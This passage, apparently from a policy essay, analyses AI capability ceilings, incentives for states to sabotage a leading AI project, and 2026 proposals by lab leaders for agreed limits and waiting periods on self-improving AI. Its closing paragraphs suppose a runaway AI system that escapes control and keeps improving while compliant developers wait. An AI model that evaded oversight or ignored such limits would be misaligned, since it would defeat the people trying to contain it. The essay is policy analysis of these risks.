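If everyone knew that the ceiling was below the takeover level, p would be zero and nobody would have this reason for sabotage. If they knew it was far above that level, p could be close to 100 percent, and sabotage would be worthwhile even at a cost of nearly 50. States would also probably have to repeat the sabotage if the ceiling were distant. An attack that sets the leader back by four months cancels a four-month lead, but both projects can then keep improving, and the former leader now has the same reason to attack its rival. If the ceiling were low, a single delay could be enough for both to reach the plateau together.

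An uncertain ceiling may be the most dangerous, because the leader and a rival can disagree about p. A leader who puts p at 5 percent would not expect an attack, while a rival who puts it at 30 percent would think one justified. They could not settle the disagreement by looking at past progress. A leader could also falsely claim that its AI had stopped improving, and even a real plateau might be temporary. Inspectors could see what a project was doing now, but they could not tell where its growth would end.

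A technological ceiling above the level needed for a takeover does little to reassure either side unless both expect to reach the ceiling at about the same time. This is one reason a government might prefer an agreed limit well below any natural one.

### Ceilings that developers agree on

Unlike a natural limit on intelligence, which stops everyone, including a runaway system, an agreed limit stops only those who comply. But people can choose where to set an agreed limit, so it could be safely below the level at which a system could take over.

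In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and political tools for this did not yet exist.

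In September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.

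In a later, more specific proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that labs measure general capability by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and agree on a score they would not pass until they could monitor their models well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, where lower is better. The article calls the measure perplexity, but standard perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the figures must come from a related measure. A lab could stay within the limit and still improve its AI because, as Pachocki acknowledged, better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score.

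On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for legislation to set a speed limit on self-improvement. As Diario TI describes it, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not say where those thresholds should be. He opposed a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

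The wait would set an artificial minimum generation time, which would rule out singular growth but not fast exponential growth. Anthropic said it would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026) called this far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagined that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits would total 12 weeks at 14 days each, about a year at 60 days, and about a year and a half at 90 days. Older models could continue the research during each wait, so the real delay might be shorter.

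Anthropic also postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, a bigger sacrifice than the 14-day wait. Neither step binds other companies. OpenAI said that its own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it could not know whether other labs were complying with similar limits. Zvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic must stay near the front of the race to lead by example, and that doing so encourages others to race too.

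Laws could make the limits compulsory, but Axios reported in early December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In September the leading labs had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. David Sacks, a science and technology adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Amodei would apply the rules only to leading developers, which would partly answer this objection but leave out smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

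International limits would be harder to enforce. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to start by defining their most urgent safety concerns and sharing research. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them coordinate against a runaway system but does not limit what either country builds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes Amodei's concern that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement.

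The lead a project could gain by cheating on an agreement depends on how quickly others detect it. Suppose that projects that comply improve by one order of magnitude a year, while one project secretly improves by one order of magnitude a month. The cheating project would be about eight times ahead if inspectors discovered it after one month, and more than 4,600 times ahead if they discovered it after four. An agreement with slower detection could therefore produce the large lead it was meant to prevent.

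A runaway system would not comply with any agreement. If it kept improving while everyone else waited, the agreement would hold back the AI that its rivals needed to contain it. Amodei's proposed waiting period has an exception for safety work, which might cover some of the AI research needed for defence. But that research could also make the defenders' own systems more capable, so someone would have to decide how much to allow, possibly within days of an escape.
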